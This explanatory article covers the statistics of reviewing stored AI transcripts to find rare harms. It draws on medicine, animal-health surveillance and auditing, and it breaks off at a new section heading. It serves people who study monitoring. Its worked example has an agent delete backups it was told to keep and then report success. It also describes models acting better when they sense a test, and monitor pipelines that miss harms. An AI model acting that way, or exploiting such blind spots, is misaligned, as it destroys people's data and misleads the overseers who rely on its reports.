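# Retrospective review of AI transcripts and its statistical limits

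## What is retrospective transcript review?

Retrospective transcript review means reading stored records of what an AI system did in order to find harmful outputs and estimate how common they are. AI developers use it to review their products' conversations with customers and the work of AI agents inside their own companies. An agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and decides for itself which step to take next. Developers often call the practice offline or asynchronous monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that "offline" means the review comes after the actions, with nothing to intercept them in real time.

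Retrospective transcript review is new in AI, but it involves an old problem. There are far more records than anyone can read, few of them are bad, and the people reading them make mistakes. Vets looking for a rare infection in a national herd have the same problem, as do hospital auditors reading patients' notes and social media moderators. Much of the vocabulary therefore comes from medicine and animal health.

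### From the log to the response

A transcript is the stored record of one conversation or one agent run. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, lists what a transcript can include: the user's messages and instructions, the model's replies, its written reasoning where available, its tool calls and their results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

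Suppose an employee asks an agent to free space on a shared drive. The agent deletes a folder of backups despite instructions to leave it alone, then reports that the job went well. The harm is already done, and what review can do about it depends on what happens to the transcript.

The system must first log the run. If it stores the final reply but not the tool calls, a reader will find only a report that the task went well. The developer then chooses whether to send every transcript for checking or only a sample, which may be random or weighted towards runs where trouble seems more likely, such as those with error messages.

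A monitor usually reads the transcripts first and flags some of them for people to review. It can be an AI model or a simpler classifier, and the crudest kind searches for particular words. Dubois and colleagues tried a word search on transcripts of agents attempting computer-security puzzles, to find the runs in which the agent had refused the task. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that used none of those words, so the researchers switched to a language model that read each transcript in full. A keyword search would not help with the deleted backups, because the monitor has to match the folder in the delete command to an instruction protecting it, perhaps two hundred steps earlier.

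Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, as GovAI points out. If this one gets through, a person reads it and judges whether it is a real case. Settling that judgement when readers disagree or the rule is unclear is called adjudication. Reviewers may have to settle, for example, whether the instruction covered that folder or whether the employee had approved the deletion in an earlier message. Dubois and colleagues think one careful reader can be enough for objective features of a transcript, but want several for subjective ones such as harmfulness, since people will often disagree about them. Finally, the company decides how to respond. It may restore the folder, remove the agent's permission to delete, change how it trains the model, or decide that no action is needed.

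### The basic terms, in 1,000 transcripts

An invented example can define the terms. A company's assistant holds 1,250 conversations in a day. A mode that keeps no record handles 250 of them, which leaves 1,000 transcripts. Ten of the 1,000 contain the harm the company is looking for. A monitor reads all 1,000 and flags 40.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
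| Not flagged | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Coverage* is the share of all AI activity that the company logs and could select for review, here 1,000 out of 1,250, or 80%. The *harm rate*, which doctors and content moderators call prevalence, is the share of transcripts that contain the harm, here 1%.

*Recall* is the share of truly harmful transcripts that a reader, human or machine, catches. The monitor's recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless transcripts correctly passed as harmless, here 958 out of 990, or about 97%. *Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that are truly harmful, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Four in five flags are false alarms despite the high specificity, because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. An error rate of about 3% on the harmless transcripts produces 32 false alarms, compared with 8 correct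 flags.

People now read only the 40 flagged transcripts, so the *sampling fraction*, the share of transcripts selected for human review, is 4%. If they recognise seven of the eight real cases and miss the other, recall for the whole pipeline is 70%, lower than the monitor's own. The remaining 960 transcripts form the *unflagged pile*. Two of them are harmful, and nobody will know unless someone reads part of the pile, which is why Dubois and colleagues advise sampling unflagged transcripts as well as flagged ones.

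Coverage is easy to forget because the results don't show which conversations were left out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Their main analysis excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, and they say their rates best represent the remaining traffic. Coverage also changes over time. Anthropic describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* how it extended offline monitoring to most other forms of its internal agent use. GovAI wants developers to publish the fraction of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment.

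### Three purposes, three samples

People review transcripts to find individual cases, to estimate a harm rate, or to give assurance that a harm is absent. Each purpose needs a different sample, though a single review often has to serve all three. Animal-health surveillance has separated these purposes for years. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) lists the same three for disease and adds early detection, which means catching a disease when it first arrives.

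Reviewers who want to find cases of harm need a sample biased as heavily as possible towards them. The useful measure is *detection yield*, the number of real harms found for a given amount of reading. In the example, the 40 flagged transcripts contain eight harms. Forty transcripts drawn at random would contain 0.4 on average, and about two-thirds of such samples would contain none.

The flagged transcripts are close to useless on their own for estimating a harm rate. Eight in 40 is 20%, twenty times the true rate. The estimate needs a probability sample, which the World Organisation for Animal Health's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* defines as one where every unit is chosen at random with a known, non-zero chance of inclusion. Simple random selection meets that condition. So does sampling some groups more heavily, provided the analyst knows each group's chance of selection and weights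 the results to match.

The error is just as easy to make with trends. The *Annual Report on surveillance for avian influenza in poultry and wild birds*, which covers the European Union in 2020, warns that targeted sampling finds the virus more efficiently but can't give a valid estimate of how common it is. A rising rate of positive tests may mean more disease, or it may mean that inspectors have got better at choosing which birds to test. Likewise, if the company improves its monitor and confirms nine harms next month, up from seven, its assistant's behavior may not have changed.

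Assurance of absence is the most demanding of the three. Proving true absence would require a perfect test on every member of the population. The documentation for epiR, an epidemiology package for the statistical language R, notes that "freedom from disease" would be better described as a probability that prevalence lies below some stated level. Vets therefore choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of disease they want to detect, and calculate how likely their survey would be to find at least one case at that level. The lower the level, the more animals they must test. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, a study of Swiss livestock, explains that Switzerland's annual surveys for two cattle diseases need large, costly samples because the country has been free of both since 1994 and the surveys have to assume a very low prevalence.

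The equivalent statement for AI is that a particular harm occurs in less than a given fraction of transcripts, if it occurs at all, with a stated level of confidence. The number of transcripts needed to support this statement can be calculated. But reading the 1,000 recorded conversations cannot show whether it also holds for the 250 that left no record.

### Review, blocking and testing

Developers can also look for harm by testing a model before release, or by running a real-time check that blocks bad outputs before they reach anyone. Retrospective review happens later than both, which is its main weakness but also the source of its advantages.

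Unlike retrospective review, real-time blocking can prevent harm. But the decision to block has to be made while the user waits, often before it is clear where the conversation is going, and each false alarm interrupts someone with an innocent request. A reviewer has the whole transcript and more time. Reviewers can also return to stored transcripts when they have a new question or learn that real-time blocking was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where one setting disabled both the blocking and the logging of flags, so only the raw transcripts could show what had happened.

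Testing before release has a different problem, which is that tests differ from real use. Testers write the prompts or choose ones they expect to cause failures, and real users do things that no tester thought of. Models can also often tell that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked whether a record came from real use or an evaluation, labelled real traffic as an evaluation 5.4% of the time and traditional test sets almost 100% of the time. So a model in real use rarely mistakes it for a test, and its transcripts are better evidence of its ordinary behaviour than its test results are. The model may still behave differently than it would unobserved, because it can recognise that the work is real and still expect somebody to read the log.

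OpenAI's own method in that work falls between testing and review. Its researchers take real conversations from an earlier model, replace the last reply with one from the new model, and search the results for misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that this replaces the worry about what a test might miss with two more tractable questions: whether the developer has simulated enough conversations, and whether its audit is sensitive enough to notice the misbehaviour in them. Both questions also apply to the review of real traffic. Very rare behaviour is hard to measure with either method. OpenAI acknowledges that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. For very rare and very severe harms, a tester who deliberately builds the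 dangerous situation has an advantage over a reviewer who must wait for it to arise.

How much it matters that review comes late depends on the kind of harm. If a harm repeats or spreads, catching the first instance can prevent most of the damage. Cameron and colleagues give the example of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, where the authorities caught the 2007 outbreak early and it cost 1.5% of what eradication had cost in 2001. After a single irreversible act, review can only help to prevent the next one.

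The same paper offers a simple way to account for delay. The chance of detecting a new outbreak in time is the chance that the affected herd is under surveillance, times the chance that someone examines it within the target period, times the chance that the examination finds the disease. The company in the example had 80% coverage and a pipeline that caught 70% of harmful transcripts. Suppose it wants to catch harms within a day, but half of its transcripts wait longer than that for review. Its chance of catching a harm in time is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28%, assuming that harm is as common in unlogged conversations as in logged ones.

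### The official account of monitoring after release

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of this wider field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with officials, companies and academics. The survey counts any measurement of a system as monitoring once the system is at least partly in use, and it gives three reasons for monitoring: to check that the system works as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and drift, and to identify unexpected consequences when people use it in new settings.

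They sort monitoring into six categories by what it measures: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure works reliably, how people interact with it, its security against attack and misuse, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects on people. Transcript review is a method that can contribute to most of these categories, but it provides little information about whether the servers are running.

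Most of the document describes unsolved problems in monitoring. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and one workshop participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Logs are scattered across different systems, and monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. Human review struggles to keep pace as a product gains users, and it is still unclear how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people have validated. Another participant complained that current efforts depend heavily on incidents that reach the news, which is a fair argument for reading transcripts instead of waiting for news reports. These points come from practitioners' testimony and quotations from the literature, which are good evidence of what people in the field find difficult but don't show how much harm their monitoring misses.

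Among the barriers in the catalogue, Rao and colleagues report a lack of high-quality "ground truth", meaning cases where the right answer is already known and against which a developer could check its monitors and readers. This lack undermines any such figure. In the example of 1,000 transcripts, ten were harmful by assumption. A real company would know only about the seven its reviewers confirmed, and would have to estimate the total from those and whatever else it is willing to read.

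## How many transcripts must be read before finding nothing means something?

When reviewers find no harm in the transcripts they read, how much this tells them about the unread ones depends on how many they read and how they chose them. The arithmetic is simplest if reviewers make no mistakes and choose transcripts at random. In practice, reviewers do make mistakes, and developers can often choose transcripts that are more likely than average to show harm, but both effects are easier to judge against this baseline.

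A hypothetical company runs an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day. One conversation in a million contains a particular serious harm, so there are ten a day, but the company doesn't know that. Its reviewers read 1,000 transcripts a day.

### What a clean sample rules out

If p is the harm rate, a transcript picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n transcripts picked independently are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. For one day's reading, that is 0.999999^1,000, or 99.9%. For a year's reading of 365,000 transcripts, it is still 69%. The company therefore has about a 31% chance of reading at least one harmful transcript in a year that contained 3,650.

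The reviewers should expect to find n × p harms, which here is 0.365. When this number is very small, it almost equals the chance of finding at least one harm, but the two soon diverge as it grows. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They correctly say that this averages one harmful output a day, but in a footnote they also treat the chance of at least one as roughly 1. It is 63%, so more than a third of days would have no harmful outputs.

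The company doesn't know p, but it can use its clean sample to estimate an upper bound. The usual 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a sample of n transcripts would have only a 5% chance of being clean. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

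| Clean transcripts read | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harms a day this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one day) | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 (one month) | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 365,000 (one year) | 1 in 122,000 | 82 |
| 3 million (about eight years) | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

If reviewers find no harms in a year, the company still can't rule out 82 harms a day. At the true rate, they would have to read for about eight years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

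Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the results were still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call a technique the method of choice based on one such study.

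A thousand clean transcripts give the same bound on the rate of harm whether they come from 100,000 conversations or 10 million, because the formula does not include the total number of conversations. Pollsters can survey large countries with modest samples for the same reason. But the number of harms at a given rate grows with usage. If usage grows tenfold and the reviewers still read 1,000 transcripts a day, a year of clean transcripts will be consistent with up to 820 harms a day instead of 82.

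The bound also applies only to the period the sample covers. If the company replaced its model every three months, the clean year bounds the average harm rate across four models. Only about 91,000 of the transcripts came from the current model, for which the bound is roughly 330 harms a day. Developers that update their models often may never collect enough transcripts from any one version to learn much about rare harms.

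Angell and colleagues provide experimental evidence that a small sample of replies can miss a lot of harmful behavior. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models and graded the replies with an automated judge. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each. A reviewer of real traffic usually has only one reply to each request and has to rely on the variety of users to bring out rare replies.

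### Exact intervals and prior beliefs

The rule of three is an approximation that only works when reviewers find no harms. The Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact method, works for any result. If reviewers find x harms in n transcripts, the interval's upper limit is the harm rate at which they would find x or fewer 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which they would find x or more 2.5% of the time.

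When x is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the interval splits its 5% allowance for error between its two ends. A one-sided version puts the whole 5% at the top, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For the clean year, the upper limit is 101 harms a day with the two-sided version and 82 with the one-sided version. Either is legitimate, but a company that publishes a bound should state which it used.

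If the reviewers instead find one harm during the year, the two-sided interval runs from 0.7 to 153 harms a day. The company now knows that the harm exists, which may matter a great deal, but it still has little idea how common the harm is.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, ran into both difficulties when they used these intervals to measure how often a model answers a single prompt harmfully. At one setting of the model's randomness they saw no harmful replies, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At a higher setting they saw four, and the limits jumped. A developer that recalculates its bound every day should expect similar jumps. In the example, a harm found just after the clean year would raise the one-sided bound from 82 a day to about 130, even if the assistant's behaviour had not changed.

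"Exact" means that the calculation uses the true binomial probabilities. The 95% means that if many companies applied the method to their own random samples, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular company's rate is below its bound. To state such a probability, the company needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the company believed about the rate before anyone read any transcripts.

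The usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. It is roughly equivalent to having already read a + b transcripts and found harm in a of them. After n clean transcripts, the updated distribution has parameters a and b + n. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, has a = b = 1. It gives a 95% bound of about 3/(n + 1), which is nearly the same as the rule of three when n is large.

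This agreement offers limited reassurance because it depends on the choice of prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found that priors meant to carry no information disagree badly when a sample is clean. A common alternative, with a = b = 0.5, would lower the bound after the clean year from 82 harms a day to 53. As a and b shrink towards zero, so does the bound. All these priors also give even odds that the harm rate is above 50%, which nobody believes about a commercial assistant.

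Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge. In their example, hospitals switch to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. If the prior is centred on the old agent's record and assigns a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high, the bound falls to 0.11%.

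An AI company could do the same with its previous model. If that model caused about one harm per million conversations, the company might choose a = 1 and b = 1 million, and its bound after a year of finding no harms would be 22 harms a day. But this prior counts as much as a million clean transcripts, which would take nearly three years to read. Whether it deserves that much weight depends on how closely the new model resembles the old one, which clean transcripts can't establish.

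All of these bounds show how high the rate could be, and it is a mistake to treat them as estimates of the actual rate. In the example, the true rate is about an eighth of the bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety evidence, describes how regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials and were found only after the drug went on sale. The authors point out that this can make these side effects look more common than they are.

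The errors grow when analysts combine several bounds. Suppose the company looks for ten different harms and finds none of them in a year. The bound on all ten together is 82 a day, the same as the bound on each, because the reviewers found no transcript containing any of the ten. Adding the ten separate bounds would give 820. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining these bounds compounds their pessimism beyond the stated 5%.

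A pessimistic estimate of a test's false-positive rate can even lead to an optimistic conclusion about a positive result. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using a prior based on expert advice, the researchers estimated 5.3%. Similarly, if a monitor has never raised a false alarm, a company that assumes the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that record could be too quick to dismiss the monitor's first flag.

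### Counting harms instead of rates

A rate is a natural measure of rudeness or bad medical advice, which occur continually in a large product. It suits the worst harms less well, because there may be only a handful of them. For these, it is more useful to ask how many occurred and what chance the reviewers had of seeing at least one.

Let f be the sampling fraction and M the number of harmful transcripts in the log. The reviewers miss a given harmful transcript with probability 1 − f and miss all M with probability (1 − f)^M, so they detect at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^M. This formula is exact when each transcript is selected independently with probability f, and a close approximation when the reviewers read a fixed number of transcripts from a large log.

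If reviewers read 1% of conversations, 299 harms must occur before they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.2%, the number is about 1,500. The company in the example samples 0.01%, so about 30,000 harms must occur, which matches the earlier result of 82 a day for a year.

Let E be the expected number of harms that occur up to and including the first one reviewers detect. The first harm adds one to the count. With probability f, reviewers read it and the count stops. Otherwise, they don't read it, and the expected number of further harms is again E. So E = 1 + (1 − f) × E, which gives E = 1/f. If reviewers sample 1% of transcripts, the first harm they detect will on average be the hundredth to occur.

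| Sampling fraction | Chance of catching a single event | Harms needed for a 95% chance of detection | Average number of harms up to the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 29,956 | 10,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1,497 | 500 |
| 1% | 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 2 |

At ten harms a day, the company in the example would wait an average of 1,000 days, or 10,000 harms, for a detection. The chance of detection passes 50% earlier, after about 6,900 harms, or 690 days. The average is longer because a few companies would wait a very long time.

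When a catastrophe happens only once, M is 1 and the formula reduces to f, so the chance of catching it depends only on the share of transcripts read. If the company hired enough people to read a million transcripts a day, a day with no harm found would rule out a harm rate above 3 in a million. But if there had been a single catastrophic conversation that day, the reviewers would have had a 90% chance of missing it. To be 95% sure of catching it, they would have to read 95% of that day's transcripts.

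### When transcripts come in clusters

Reviewers sometimes choose 100 users at random and read ten conversations from each, because some kinds of misuse only become obvious over several conversations. But one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if a user's conversations are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if each user's conversations are either all harmful or all harmless.

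Correlated transcripts provide less information because correlation increases the variance of their sum. If each transcript has variance σ², then m unrelated transcripts have a total variance of mσ². A correlation of ρ between each pair adds m(m − 1) terms of ρσ² each, so the total becomes mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 1,000 transcripts therefore provide about as much information as 270 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 3.7). If they are all clean, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 1.1% instead of 0.3%. This bound is approximate because the rule of three assumes independent transcripts and nobody can measure ρ well for a harm they haven't yet seen.

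The problem is worst when a few users account for most of the harm. For example, one user might be responsible for all 300 harmful conversations in a set. If reviewers select each transcript independently with a 1% chance, they have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the 300. If they instead select 1% of users and read everything from each, they do the same amount of reading on average but have only a 1% chance of finding any harm, because they would have to select that one user. Where it is important to read several conversations together, it may be better to sample single transcripts, then open the rest of a user's history when one looks suspicious.

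### Severity and the auditor's answer

A harm rate counts an insult and a deleted hospital database as one harmful transcript each. Auditors use a similar method, attributes sampling, to measure how often a company's staff depart from its procedures. In *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, every departure counts equally, regardless of the amount of money involved. Counting equally works for checking whether staff follow a rule, but it is a poor way to decide how many transcripts to read when some failures do a million times more harm than others.

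A rough model relates the number of transcripts worth reading to the damage a fault does. Suppose a new fault appears in the assistant once a year on average and repeats until a reviewer first sees it, when the company fixes it. If each occurrence does damage c and reviewers read a fraction f of transcripts, the damage averages c/f a year. With N conversations a year and a cost of r to read each transcript, reading costs f × N × r a year. The total is lowest when f is the square root of c/(N × r), so a fault that does a hundred times as much damage justifies reading ten times as many transcripts. At $1 per transcript, the company in the example should read about 1,650 a day for a fault that does $100 of damage each time, and about 165,000 a day for one that does $1 million.

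The model doesn't apply to a catastrophe that happens only once. The chance of catching it and the cost of reading both rise in direct proportion to the number of transcripts read, so if the first 1% is worth reading for this purpose, the last 1% is too. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US regulator of company auditors, similarly weighs the cost of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. If these don't justify accepting some uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data."

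Auditors also have a long-established method for finding rare and serious problems such as fraud. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a guide from the agency that audits the US government for Congress, calls it *discovery sampling*. It works like a veterinary survey with a design prevalence, but uses an intolerable rate of fraud instead of a level of disease. In GAO's example, the auditor wants a 95% chance of finding an error if 500 records contain errors at the intolerable rate of 1%, which is five errors. The guide's table gives a sample size of 225. The formula for counting harms gives the same chance of detection, since 1 − 0.55^5 is 95%. The auditors read until they find an error or reach the end of the sample.

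Finding an error doesn't prove that the error rate is at least as high as the intolerable rate, although the guide tells auditors that it does. The guide's own table shows that if 500 records contain only one error, a sample of 225 has a 45% chance of including it. Finding an error is still a good reason to read more, as GAO also suggests.

Auditors can use discovery sampling because their populations are often small, and reading 225 records out of 500 is feasible. If there were five harms among 10 million daily conversations, reviewers would have to read the same 45%, or 4.5 million transcripts a day. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes clients who balk even when auditors tell them to inspect 300 items out of 1,000, and who often choose to "live dangerously" to save money. The report recommends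 using other information about the inventory to reduce the sample. Like an informative prior, this saves work only to the extent that the information is accurate.

Routine audit tests allow much higher error rates than AI developers could accept for serious harms. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) requires at least 45 transactions when a sample also serves to test a company's controls. If all 45 are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 6%. The PCAOB suggests that a tolerable rate of 5%, or possibly less, might be reasonable when an auditor intends to rely heavily on a control. For the assistant in the example, a 5% failure rate would mean failures in 500,000 conversations a day.

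Auditors can accept these rates because they don't rely on random sampling for the largest items. GAO's manual gives the example of checking every inventory item worth more than $10 million and sampling the rest. AICPA describes a company that spent $2 million on new equipment and buildings in 405 purchases, five of which account for $1.6 million. An auditor who examines those five covers 80% of the money. Auditors can use monetary unit sampling for the rest, which gives every dollar an equal chance of selection, so a $100,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one.

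AI developers can't copy this directly, because a transcript doesn't show how much damage the system could have done, the way an invoice shows its value. The nearest substitute is to sort transcripts by what the system was able to do at the time. An agent with permission to move money or delete backups can cause much greater losses than one that can only answer questions, and the developer knows each agent's permissions before reading any transcripts. The developer could read every transcript from agents with such permissions and a sample of the rest. This is less reliable than sorting invoices by size, because a conversation with no tools can still contain instructions for making a weapon.

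A reviewer who reads the whole log can still miss problems for two reasons that auditors recognise. First, the log may be incomplete. To find items missing from the accounts, the PCAOB advises auditors in its standard to start from another source, such as shipping documents, and check that each shipment was recorded. An AI developer could similarly start from its billing records, or from the files its agents changed, and look for the matching transcripts. Second, someone may examine a document that contains an error and fail to notice it. Auditors count this as part of nonsampling risk, which the PCAOB says proper planning and supervision can make negligible.

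## What happens when reviewers make mistakes or disagree?

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer always recognises a harmful transcript and never flags a harmless one. Real reviewers, human or machine, make both mistakes. A developer that knows these error rates can correct its estimates, although the correction becomes very unreliable when harm is rare. Often nobody knows the error rates, and the main sign of mistakes is that two reviewers disagree about the same transcript.

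### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and 99% specificity reads a million transcripts, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. Some of the things developers look for are about this rare: OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the share of ChatGPT messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at around 0.01%. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful transcripts, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged transcripts, or 0.9%, are harmful.

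OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall. For half of the flags to be real at this harm rate, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.991%.

If p is the harm rate, r the recall and s the specificity, the share of transcripts that the monitor flags is

apparent rate = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s).

The first term represents real harms and the second represents false alarms. In the example, the apparent rate is 1.0089%, about a hundred times the true rate. It is also nearly useless for spotting trends, because doubling the number of harms would raise it only to 1.0178%, and a slight shift in what users talk about could easily hide that increase.

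An analyst who knows r and s can work backwards. Collecting the terms in p gives apparent rate = (1 − s) + p × (r + s − 1), and therefore

p = (apparent rate + s − 1) ÷ (r + s − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the same derivation for medical studies. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that a harmless population would produce, and the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for missed cases. In the example, 0.010089 − 0.01 is 0.000089, and dividing by 0.89 recovers the true rate of one in 10,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) extended the method to AI models that grade other models' outputs (AI judges) and added a confidence interval.

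### Where the correction fails

The formula gives the right answer in this example only because the analyst uses the exact specificity, 99%. If the analyst believed it was 99.1%, the formula would give a harm rate of 12 in 10,000, twelve times the true rate. At 98.9%, it would give minus 10 in 10,000, which is impossible.

Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does when calculating how many people carry antibodies to a disease. This is reasonable, since a rate can't be negative, but the zero only means that the monitor raised fewer flags than the analyst expected from false alarms alone, which is weak evidence that there was no harm.

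Measuring specificity more precisely takes a lot of labelling. The developer would need about 38,000 transcripts that it knew to be harmless to measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point. It would need about 19 million such transcripts to estimate a harm rate of one in 10,000 to within half its value, even if it knew everything else perfectly.

A survey early in the coronavirus pandemic had this problem. Stanford researchers tested 3,330 people in the surrounding county for antibodies, and 50 tests, or 1.5%, came back positive. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias*, point out that this would imply about 29,000 people exposed in the county, when there were fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases. A false-positive rate of 1.5% would have produced the same result with nobody infected. The published interval for the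 infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) recalculated it as 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly by allowing for possible differences in the test's error rates between laboratories.

AI developers face a similar problem if they measure a monitor's error rates on one kind of transcript and apply them to another. The same reviewer can be accurate on clear cases and poor on borderline ones. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of people checking machine-generated alarms about industrial vibration, found that reviewers wrongly confirmed 58% of the false alarms in a deliberately difficult test. For the easier groups of alarms, the researchers assumed that reviewers would wrongly confirm 5% to 10% of false alarms. They therefore corrected each group separately, using a range of error rates for each.

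The error rates can also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, r + s − 1, measures how good a judge is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator. When Fiedler used error rates measured on one model to correct the results for both, the interval for one comparison confidently favoured the less accurate model. Exam answers aren't harmful transcripts, but a developer that checks its monitor on an old model's transcripts and then compares the new model with the old one is also assuming that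 the error rates are the same for both.

No correction can help if the pipeline catches nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in a test batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With no flags and a recall of zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero.

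The AI judge often noticed the problem, but the pipeline it was part of still had a recall of zero. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming the order. But the judge's scoring sheet had only three headings, "intent", "brand voice" and "personalization", so it marked down 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation passed then did not use the scores. These numbers come from a small company testing its own product on scripted customers, and may not apply elsewhere.

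### How mistakes weaken a clean sample

Missed cases also weaken the rule of three, which lets reviewers who find no harm in n transcripts rule out harm rates above about 3/n. A reviewer reports a harm only if the transcript contains one, with probability p, and the reviewer recognises it, with probability r. The chance that n random transcripts produce no report is therefore (1 − p × r)^n, and reviewers must read about 3/(p × r) transcripts to reduce this chance to 5%.

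For a harm rate of one in 10,000, perfect reviewers would need to read 30,000 transcripts. At 90% recall they would need about 33,000, at 50% they would need 60,000, and at 20% they would need 150,000. Reviewers at the company in the previous section read 365,000 transcripts in a year and found no harms, but there could still have been as many as 82 undetected harms a day. If they recognise only half of the harms they read, there could have been as many as 164.

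The developer has to estimate recall from known harmful transcripts, and it seldom has many. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, the estimate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval is 68% to 99%. At 68% recall, the required sample is about 44,000 transcripts, compared with 33,000 at 90%. Recall measured on one harm may also not apply to another. Reviewers who catch nine in ten threats of violence may catch none of the subtler attempts to manipulate a user, and then no number of clean transcripts can show that such attempts are rare. Recall can fall further when harm is rare or reviewers are tired.

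### Agreement when nobody knows the truth

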